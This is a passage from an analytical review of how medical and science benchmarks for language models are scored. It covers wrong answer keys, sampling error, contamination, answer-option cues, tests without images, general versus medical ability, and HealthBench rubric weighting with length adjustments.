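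Phan and colleagues did their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set. An answer counted as disputed only after several reviewers had considered the question and its author had had a chance to reply. If one reviewer's objection is enough, the 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Phan and colleagues point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Those answers may be correct, but an answer that only its author can confirm is a weak basis for marking other answers wrong.

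Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough correction of Humanity's Last Exam so far. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions, some of which had been faulty only in the accompanying explanation. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because nobody could settle whether they were sound.

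One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question is what share of proposals the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer key gave a figure below 1 to account for small rounding differences in hardware. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been marked wrong.

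Scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 points on the corrected set. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some rise on those questions was inevitable because the filter had picked questions where models disagreed with the key. The checkers also saw the models' answers, which might have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. The order of the seven models in the main results stayed the same, except that the corrections broke one tie.

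The corrections also weaken the common criticism that models are overconfident. Phan and colleagues had found that models gave wrong answers to these questions with great confidence. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Part of the apparent overconfidence arose because the model was confident in correct answers that the original key marked wrong.

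### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose that 10 of Diamond's 198 keys are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly disagrees with the key ten times and scores 188 out of 198, or 94.9%. More generally, let w be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the questions with correct keys, and g the probability that it matches a wrong key. Its expected score is

a(1 − w) + gw.

A model that is always right has a = 1 and g = 0, so it scores 1 − w. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

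In his NYU essay, Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. He argues that a benchmark with many errors is still useful for comparing models that score below its ceiling. Above the ceiling, he expects further gains to come mainly from models getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

Another worked example on Vals AI's page shows how that could happen. It concerns a titration, in which a chemist adds one solution to another until the reaction is complete. A 0.056 g iron pellet dissolves in 10 ml of 0.1 mol/l hydrobromic acid, and the chemist adds 0.02 mol/l permanganate. The task is to find the volumes of permanganate that use up first the iron and then the bromide. The official answer is 25 and 35 ml. But 0.056 g of iron is one millimole, and each permanganate ion reacts with five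 iron ions, so the iron uses up 0.2 millimoles of permanganate, or 10 ml. The bromide uses up another 10 ml. The volumes should therefore be 10 and 20 ml, but no option lists them. A good chemist could still pick the official answer, because it is the only option whose two volumes are 10 ml apart.

Experts who reviewed Diamond for Recchia and colleagues marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar number statistically. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, but they may converge on another answer if the answer key is wrong. Six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis had that pattern, a slightly lower rate than across all 19,164 benchmark questions it covered. The pattern doesn't prove that a particular question's key is wrong, since a well-made wrong option can also attract strong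 models.

Statistical flags of this kind find real faults. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers used a related method to pick out fifty suspicious questions, then inspected them by hand and found substantive flaws in up to 84%. Some questions were ambiguous, some had a wrong answer key, and others had a faulty marking program, which might, for example, reject "4.00" because the key is "4".

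Medical answer keys have the same problem. Clinicians who relabelled MedQA in 2024 judged 7.4% of its questions unfit for evaluation because they lacked essential information, were labelled with a wrong answer, or had several reasonable answers.

| Questions | Who checked them | Share in doubt | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Experts, for Recchia and colleagues | 3.5% | 96.5% |
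| MedQA | Clinicians, in 2024 | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public set | Phan and colleagues | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | about 30% | about 70% |

The ceilings are approximate, because a good model can still match the official answer to a doubtful question. The highest score on Vals AI's final MedQA table was 96.5%, about four points above the ceiling. Even if that model answered every sound question correctly, it must have matched the key on more than half of the unfit ones, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. These extra matches don't make the model a better doctor. Some are expected, since a model that picks one of two defensible answers will often pick the official one. Others may occur because the model has learned what examiners prefer or because the questions were in its training data.

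Nananukul and Kejriwal also had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys for 612 medical exam questions, most of which the tested models had missed or disagreed about. It was not shown the models' answers or why each question had been selected, and it answered each question before judging the key. It flagged 136 keys, and a second review upheld 125 of those flags. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the ranking of the twelve models.

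The audit also included 94 questions on which none of the twelve models gave the keyed answer and at least eight gave the same alternative. The audit upheld the flag on 59 of them. Agreement among models against the key is therefore a useful warning sign that the key may be wrong. But an auditor that is a language model may share the other models' misconceptions. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions so that clinicians could review them.

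### Sampling error among the leaders

Diamond has 198 questions, so each one counts for about half a percentage point. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly three points either way.

In September 2026 the top three models on Vals AI's Diamond leaderboard were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI tests models both with and without worked examples, and the scores are consistent with an average of the two. If so, first and second place differ by one answer out of 396. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3%. It gives Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, while Vals AI gives the same model 94.4%. That 0.9-point difference between evaluators is larger than the 0.75-point gap between first and third place on Vals AI's leaderboard.

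Since all models answer the same questions, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than the two separate intervals suggest. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A lead of a given size is most significant when the leader gets all of these right. If the two models were equally good, the chance of either model doing so would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%, for five questions and 3.1% for six. A lead therefore has to be at least six questions, or three points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, Vals AI's results can't distinguish the leader from any of the next fourteen models.

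With seven unreliable answer keys, the highest score a model could earn on GPQA Diamond by answering correctly is about 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score is almost exactly that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are within one standard error of it. If ten keys are wrong, Astra gave the same wrong answer as the key on two or three questions. Diamond scores therefore can't show which of these models is better at science, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases. Larger differences between lower scores are still informative. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, and neither sampling error nor faulty keys could explain more than a small part of the rise since then.

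Sampling error also limits checks on developers' claims. The research group Epoch AI compared the Diamond scores reported for eight developers' models with its own results and found no significant differences. Its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have detected only discrepancies of at least about 4 to 6 points. The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but it would not detect a score inflated by two points, which is larger than the gap between the current leaders.

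Mistakes in the set-up can distort scores far more than any of this. In a test for *The Metanym Game* (2026), researchers first limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 41% (82 of 198 questions) because the scoring program could not read an answer in 103 of its responses, many of which the limit had cut short. It got 86% of the other 95 right. Judged by the first score alone, one of the strongest models would have ranked alongside GPT-4. The researchers then raised the limit and repeated the questions whose answers had been unreadable.

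Halving the sampling error would take four times as many questions, or about 790 of Diamond's quality. GPQA originally cost roughly $600 for each question that reached Diamond, so 790 would cost about $480,000. The new questions would also have to be harder than the present ones, which would make them harder to check.

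## Whether a right answer shows reasoning

A match with a sound answer key shows that a model's answer is right, but not how the model reached it. The third premise, that right answers come from the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test, can therefore fail even when the marking is right. A model may recall the question, pick up cues in the options, or respond to some detail of the case that points to the answer for reasons unrelated to medicine. It may also be good at tests of every kind, in which case its score is weak evidence of ability in medicine or science in particular.

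Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so researchers change the question and see how the answer changes. If the model is reasoning, its answer should stay the same when the change leaves the medical problem intact, but removing the finding that decides the diagnosis should have a large effect. The usual weakness of these experiments is that the altered question may not pose the same problem.

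### Recall of the question

To detect recall, researchers can compare a model's results on cases published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses case reports that medical journals published in the first half of 2025. Each report became three to six questions, with ten options apiece, that follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care. After 239 physicians checked it, the benchmark had 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions. In a pilot study with reports of different ages, GPT-5 got up to 45% of the older cases right, but scored nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its cutoff.

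The best of 26 models scored 35.7% on the finished benchmark, which probably understates how well it did. The figure is "case accuracy", and if that means getting every question in a case right, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score about 35% on cases of average length. Chief physicians did better than all the models, and the best models did slightly better than attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 had one of the highest scores, but it also wrote and critiqued the questions, which could have affected its result.

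*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from online communities where verified physicians answer medical questions. Models' open-ended answers were marked against rubrics derived from the physicians' replies. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%, and 84% of the 38 models did worse on cases that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff than on earlier ones.

Both teams cite contamination as a cause of these falls, but a model can also do worse on recent cases because medicine has changed since its training ended. Wang and colleagues attribute their gap to both causes without separating them. Yan and colleagues report that models regained much of the lost performance when given relevant medical knowledge. This suggests that the models did worse more because they lacked facts than because they could no longer rely on memorised answers, unless the same material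 would have helped equally with the older cases. Recent cases of diseases whose treatment hasn't changed would separate the two explanations better. Diagnosing ordinary appendicitis in a new patient requires no new knowledge, so a fall on such cases would be hard to explain without contamination, provided they were no harder than the old ones.

Benchmarks built from recent cases also become outdated. A model released in late 2026 may well have trained on journal articles from early 2025, so the first version of LiveClin no longer protects against recall in new models. Its developers plan to update it twice a year, and LiveMedBench adds cases weekly. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa et al., 2026) instead introduces a benchmark whose questions can be generated afresh, so there is no fixed set to memorise.

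### Cues in the options

If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, the options contain clues to the answer. Someone who saw only the options for MedQA's chlamydia question (chlamydia, syphilis, tuberculosis and lupus) could guess that the question was about a sexually transmitted infection, then choose chlamydia because it is more common than syphilis.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments on whether a right answer shows reasoning. In a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues, models that saw only the options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation and a preference for certain answers didn't fully explain the result. The models also used relations among the options, and could sometimes infer the question. A high score without the question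 shows that the options contain cues, but a model may not rely on them when it can read the question.

GPQA's non-expert testers, who saw the options, scored only nine points above chance on its graduate-level science questions, so any cues that people can notice in the options must be weak. Models may detect cues that people miss. Lasik and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained to answer from the options alone did much better than chance. A test-taker can also combine cues with partial knowledge. In GPQA's faulty titration question, for example, a chemist could find the official answer from the gap between the two volumes. About three-quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam have no options and so avoid this problem.

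In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on seeing the expected answer. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions with and without the change, and were instructed to reason step by step.

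| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Three rows name two models because the article's text and its table assign the middle results differently. The press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, mistakenly reports the drops as numbers of wrong answers. It says DeepSeek-R1 got 6 questions wrong, but the model got 5 wrong in the original form and 11 in the altered one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the one for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 3 to 19 points. Their end points are all multiples of 1/74, so the researchers may have calculated them on 74 questions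 rather than 68.

A model that truly reasons might still score differently on the two versions, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should score the same because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. In the original, the model can succeed by comparing the options and choosing the best one. In the altered version, it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, including one that may be a reasonable second choice. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, presumably in many cases because another option had become defensible. Test-takers may also avoid "none of the other answers" because exam writers seldom make it the correct choice. Lasik and colleagues, who use the same substitution, describe it as a test of whether a model can abstain.

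The size of the drop alone can't show what share of answers came from pattern matching, but two controls would help. Doctors could take the altered questions, which would show how much of the drop also occurs in people. Researchers could also add "none of the other answers" as a wrong option while keeping the right one, to see whether the phrase alone distracts models. The differences between models are more informative than the size of the drop, since all six were given the same questions. Scores fell far less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length, than for the other four.

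Lasik and colleagues altered questions on a much larger scale. They gathered 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including English versions of some, and altered 68% of them in one of four ways. They removed the options from some questions and replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct" in others. The model had to list every true statement if the original options were combinations of numbered statements. It had to select both C and D if an original option read "C and D are correct". The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the altered English questions than on the originals, and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. The researchers found little evidence of contamination, so recall is unlikely to explain much of the original scores.

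Losing the chance to guess accounts for little of the drop in scores. A model that scores 85% on five-option questions knows about 81% of the answers if it guesses the rest, so it would lose only four points. Stricter marking could account for much more. When the answer is a list of true statements, it gets credit only if the whole list is right, and a model that judges each of five statements correctly 95% of the time, independently, will get the whole list right only 77% of the time. Some of the altered questions were also flawed, and medical experts who reviewed 1,200 open answers discarded 167 because the question was unclear, invalid or outdated. The drop is good evidence that ordinary exam scores overstate what models can do without options, but part of it occurs because the altered exam is harder.

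Sorting questions by the kind of thinking they require avoids the problem of altering them. *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, labels each one as requiring either understanding or multi-step reasoning. Models were on average about five points less accurate on the reasoning questions. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the gap was 2.2 points for models trained to reason at length and 5.5 for the others. On open questions, the two groups had similar gaps of 7.3 and 7.8 points. This may be because long reasoning helps partly by letting a model eliminate options, which is less useful with a patient than in an exam.

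### Shortcuts in the case text and images

Questions about X-rays, rashes and tissue samples allow a simple test, since a model that answers as well without the picture can't have been reading it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) applied this and several other tests to questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). A version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 under the title *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The preprint gives these results for accuracy with and without the images:

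| Model | *JAMA*, with image | *JAMA*, text only | *NEJM* questions that need the image, with image | The same, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Clinicians who rated the benchmarks found that most *JAMA* questions can be answered from the text, as a good doctor could do, so the small drops on these questions are not evidence of a shortcut. The *NEJM* subset is more informative because the researchers chose questions that require the image. Chance on these is 20%, and four of the models scored between 34% and 38% without it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the percentages fit a set of 175 questions, which gives a standard error of under four points. GPT-4o scored below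 chance because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response to a missing image.

Another experiment helps to explain how GPT-5 scored above chance without images. The researchers replaced one, two, three and then all four of the wrong options with other plausible ones. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, which is chance. The right answer was still among the options, so GPT-5 could still have chosen it if it had memorized that answer. More likely, something about the original wrong options hinted at the answer, or GPT-5 needed the full set to recall the question. With images, replacing all four wrong options raised its accuracy to 91%, so the new options were easy to rule out for a model that could see the picture.

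Another test replaced the image with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. A model that relies on the image should change its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points for three of the other four models. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* interprets this as a sign that models had learned which answers go with which questions. But the case text had been written for the original image, and a doctor might also reasonably hesitate if the history suggested one disease and the scan suggested another.

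The researchers also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the *NEJM* questions and on a set of radiology questions for every model except o4-mini. In a manual audit, some correct answers came with explanations that described features not present in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start and then built a detailed argument on the mistake. A clinician therefore can't rely on the explanation to check the answer. But a false explanation doesn't prove that the answer was a guess, because a written explanation isn't a record of how the model computed its answer.

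These percentages may not hold for current models. GPT-5, the newest model in the preprint, had been out for about ten months when the journal version appeared, and OpenAI has since released several successors. But newer models still depend heavily on the format of text questions. The twelve that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested without answer options in September 2026 lost 31 points on average, and Qwen3.5-122B's losses on the Polish exams were similar. Neither experiment used images, so neither shows whether newer models have stopped guessing at pictures they can't see.

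A right answer can also hide weak intermediate steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. According to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, the study tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standardized cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models were accurate when naming the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A doctor normally makes this list first and uses it to decide which tests to order, so a patient whose disease is missing from it might not get the right test. The comparison isn't quite even, since a list can go wrong in more ways than a single answer, but a benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would miss the weakness.

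### Medical skill or general ability

Altering questions can't show whether a score measures anything specific to medicine. If models ranked in almost the same order on MedQA, logic puzzles and history quizzes, MedQA would identify strong models but provide no evidence of a separate medical ability. To look for one, researchers need the scores of many models on many tests, so they can check whether medical tests correlate more with each other than with unrelated ones.

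A high correlation between medical tests is therefore not enough. If tests 1 and 2 correlate at r₁₂ across models, and their correlations with a measure of general ability g are r₁g and r₂g, the correlation that remains once g is held constant is

(r₁₂ − r₁g r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)).

If two medical tests each correlate at 0.92 with general ability and at 0.85 with each other, their correlation after controlling for general ability is 0.02, so general ability explains practically the whole relationship. If they instead correlate at 0.90 with each other, the remaining correlation is 0.35, which would be evidence that they share something more, perhaps medical knowledge or only a similar question format.

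*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this kind of analysis to 4,395 open models, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles with no medical tests. The tasks include answering questions about a table of penguins and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size, so size accounts for some of the overlap but far from all of it.

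The thesis then uses factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few underlying abilities. In the basic model,

x = Lf + e,

x is a model's scores on the tasks, f its underlying abilities, L the weight of each ability in each task, and e the error. A standard analysis with five factors produced one that dominated the rest. It accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it was related to model size (R² = 0.47). Two earlier studies that the thesis reviews, on different sets of tests, had also found a broad factor linked to size. One named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence testing.

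To obtain more specific abilities, the thesis changed its analysis to let abilities depend on a language model's size and to assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near chance and near the ceiling, instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then split into two of similar importance, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. According to the thesis, combining both changes removed a factor that stood in for size. But a version with the S-curve and without size split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. The combined version also predicted scores better than a rival method on 12 of 19 tasks left out of the analysis, though the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

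The apparent strength of general ability therefore depends partly on the statistical model, and an analysis of medical scores would have the same problem. Its data could come from a collection such as *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source suite of medical tasks. The analysis would also need the same language models' scores on non-medical tests, because a factor common to all the medical scores could be medical skill or general ability.

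Existing results suggest that general ability matters a great deal. On LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues found that the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while Baichuan M3, a model specialised for medicine, scored 25.6%. Some medically trained models also scored below their general counterparts on MR-Bench. Neither result rules out a distinct medical ability, since GPT-5.2 may know more medicine.

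The answer may also depend on which models researchers compare. The 4,395 models in the thesis range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Across such a wide range, nearly any test will separate the large models from the small ones, so scores on different tests will correlate. A hospital usually chooses among a few leading models of similar general ability. Differences in medical skill could matter more among these models, but correlations across so few would be too uncertain to show it.

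## How answers are scored against a rubric

Open-ended questions avoid the cues that multiple-choice options can give. Many newer medical benchmarks use them and score the answers against rubrics, usually with a language model as grader. The scoring rule is simple arithmetic, but it determines whether a mistake loses a model many points or almost none.

### From criteria to a score

An expert reads one prompt and writes a list of criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of a given answer. The expert gives each criterion a weight, which is positive for something a good answer contains and negative for an error. A grader then reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Finally, a program adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total of the positive weights:

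score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of OpenAI's benchmark, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes and a fear of needles who asks what she should know before starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and makes neither error, so it scores 22/22.

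Negative weights lower the numerator but don't enter the denominator. If the sample answer had also invented a clinical detail, it would have scored (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. An answer with both errors and none of the good points would score −45%. HealthBench allows negative scores on single conversations but raises the overall average to zero if it is negative. GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0 on the hardest HealthBench questions in 2025, so its average before this adjustment may have been negative.

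### How minor criteria make up for a vital one

Suppose someone writes that a relative has collapsed and won't wake up. An expert might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 |
| Tells the user to check breathing | +5 |
| Describes the recovery position | +5 |
| Lists likely causes | +4 |
| Asks about medicines | +3 |
| Advises on follow-up | +3 |

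An answer that covers everything except calling an ambulance scores 20/30, or 67%. One that says only to call an ambulance and check breathing scores 15/30, or 50%. The second answer is much safer, but the first scores higher because four lesser criteria (recovery position, causes, medicines and follow-up) are together worth 15 points, while calling an ambulance is worth only 10.

The expert could give the ambulance a larger weight, w. The two answers would then score 20/(20 + w) and (w + 5)/(20 + w), so the safer one comes out ahead once w exceeds 15. But the unsafe answer still gets a respectable score. Pushing it down to 10% would take a weight of 180, and the other five criteria would then hardly affect anyone's score. Other rules deal with the omission more directly:

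| Rule | Everything except the ambulance | Only ambulance and breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as above | 67% | 50% |
| Ambulance worth 20 points | 50% | 63% |
| Extra penalty of 10 points for omitting the ambulance | 33% | 50% |
| Cap of 30% on answers without the ambulance | 30% | 50% |
| Score of 0 without the ambulance | 0% | 50% |
| Ambulance, breathing and recovery position earn their 20 points only together | 33% | 0% |

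A cap on the score still reflects some of the rest of the answer, whereas a required criterion treats every answer that fails it as equally bad. Groups of criteria that must all be met suit procedures in which each step is useless without the others. Such a group is a poor choice here because it gives no credit to an answer that says to call an ambulance but omits the recovery position.

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the zero rule to 92 questions about lung cancer. Its rubrics divide positive criteria into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and errors into four grades of harm. An answer that contains any error of the worst grade, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, scores zero whatever else it includes. Zhao and colleagues apply the same rule in Med Evidence Bench. The rule mainly targets harmful content, so it might miss omissions.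 In *GAPS*, an answer that omits a must-have treatment loses that criterion's points, but scores zero only if the rubric also lists the omission as a critical error.

Strict rules also make scores more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails a vital criterion 5% of the time, a perfect answer to the emergency question loses an average of 1.7 points under the additive rule and 5 under the zero rule. With five required criteria and independent mistakes at the same error rate, 23% of perfect answers would score zero under the zero rule.

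Requiring a response to meet every criterion is stricter still. A commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* thread quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 on a benchmark of legal work, where the model met 92.0% of criteria on average but met all of them on only 16.91% of tasks. The two figures are compatible, since a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all the criteria on a 21-criterion task about 17% of the time. If every criterion mattered, a lawyer could have used the model's work unchanged on only 16.91% of tasks.

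Chen and colleagues tested five models and found that they met the most important criteria more often than the minor ones. GPT-5 met more than 80% of the must-have criteria on factual and explanatory questions, and all the models did progressively worse on the should-have and nice-to-have criteria. Critical errors were rare for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Opus 4 committed 25% of those listed for the hardest questions. That is only roughly four errors, because there were seven such questions with about 16 critical errors listed in total. Overall, credit for minor points that makes up for missed vital ones is unlikely to explain most of a model's score, but an average can hide the answers where this happens.

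### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, an average of just under ten per conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The users include patients and health professionals. The model writes only the next reply, which GPT-4.1 grades in OpenAI's original set-up.

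Each criterion belongs to one of five axes:

| Axis | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness, such as asking for missing information | 16% |
| Communication quality | 8% |
| Following instructions | 4% |

Nearly five times as many criteria assess completeness as assess communication. An answer that buries the important advice in a long list may therefore lose few points, even though a worried patient might miss it.

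The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. Averaging across themes also lets gains on one offset losses on another. Emergency referrals account for 482 conversations, or 9.6%. If a model lost a third of the points in each of these by failing to send people for urgent care, its overall score would fall by only 3.2 points. Slightly fuller answers on other themes could make up for that loss, so anyone concerned about emergencies needs the score for that theme and, preferably, the share of answers that missed the referral.

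HealthBench has two subsets. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that were difficult for leading models, and o3 had the highest score at release, 32%. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and replaces the criteria written for each conversation with a short list that physicians validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 34 of these criteria. Even with validated criteria, physicians who graded the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

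Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told reporters that grading answers against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Chen and colleagues object that physicians chose the weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. They generate their own criteria from a clinical guideline and the research it cites, which makes each criterion easier to trace. But someone still has to decide how many points a recovery position is worth compared with a follow-up appointment, because that can't be derived from a guideline.

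### Length penalties and current scores

Under additive scoring, longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. They also have more chances to contain errors, but a careful model can add correct material of little use to the reader and gain points for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that long answers can raise scores artificially, and reports scores adjusted for length:

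adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the answer's length in characters and k is a penalty that differs between benchmarks. It is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' requests, 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard and 0.20 for Consensus. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters, which is roughly 300 words, receive a bonus at the same rate.

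GPT-6 Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional was 68.2, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The length penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters above 2,000, so the score drops by 3.5 points to 64.7. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 results for two models with its 2026 results for two newer ones. OpenAI published the 2025 figures for the launch of GPT-5, and they are not adjusted for length.

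| Benchmark | GPT-4o, 2025 results | GPT-5 with thinking, 2025 results | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw / adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, raw / adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0 | 67.2 | 55.6 / 57.0 | 56.9 / 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0 | 46.2 | 31.1 / 33.1 | 34.2 / 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 88.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 / 95.5 | 95.4 / 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | – | – | 64.1 / 60.5 | 68.2 / 64.7 |

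The raw HealthBench scores of GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 are not a sound basis for saying that either model gives better health advice. Astra's score was about ten points lower, but answer length may account for much of the difference. Astra's answers averaged only 1,760 characters. OpenAI's 2025 chart doesn't give lengths, but if GPT-5's answers averaged about 3,500 characters, its length-adjusted score would have been the same as Astra's. Changes in the grader or test settings could also contribute to the difference.

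The adjustment can also change which model comes first. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison of five models, Astra ranks third on HealthBench by raw score, behind GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, but first after adjustment. It leads HealthBench Professional with or without the adjustment, so that result is more secure. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes an extreme case in which one training run scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment and 3.8 after it.

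A single rate for all answers is a crude correction for length. In the emergency example, another 500 characters that satisfy one more 3-point criterion raise the score by 10 points, far more than any of the penalties. A model therefore still gains by adding material if it guesses what the rubric contains. The bonus for short answers would give an empty answer 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, over 40% of Astra's score, unless OpenAI's full procedure sets a limit. The length of a useful answer also depends on the question, so a penalty that suits a request for a drug dose may be too harsh for a referral letter.

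HealthBench Consensus is saturated, with all five models in OpenAI's comparison scoring between 95.1 and 95.6 after adjustment. GPT-5 had already reached 95.7 in 2025. OpenAI also believes that HealthBench as a whole is "approaching a noise ceiling" for leading models, where further gains would be hard to distinguish from noise in the scoring, and it recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

Scores from other laboratories aren't on the same scale, because they also depend on the grader. NAVER's team used GPT-5-mini as grader and found that its own KMed-31B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its premises, had the highest raw score on Hard, with 51.5 against 42.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The order changed after scores were adjusted for length. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes another medical model, does not compare its scores with published ones because its grader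 gave different results from OpenAI's.

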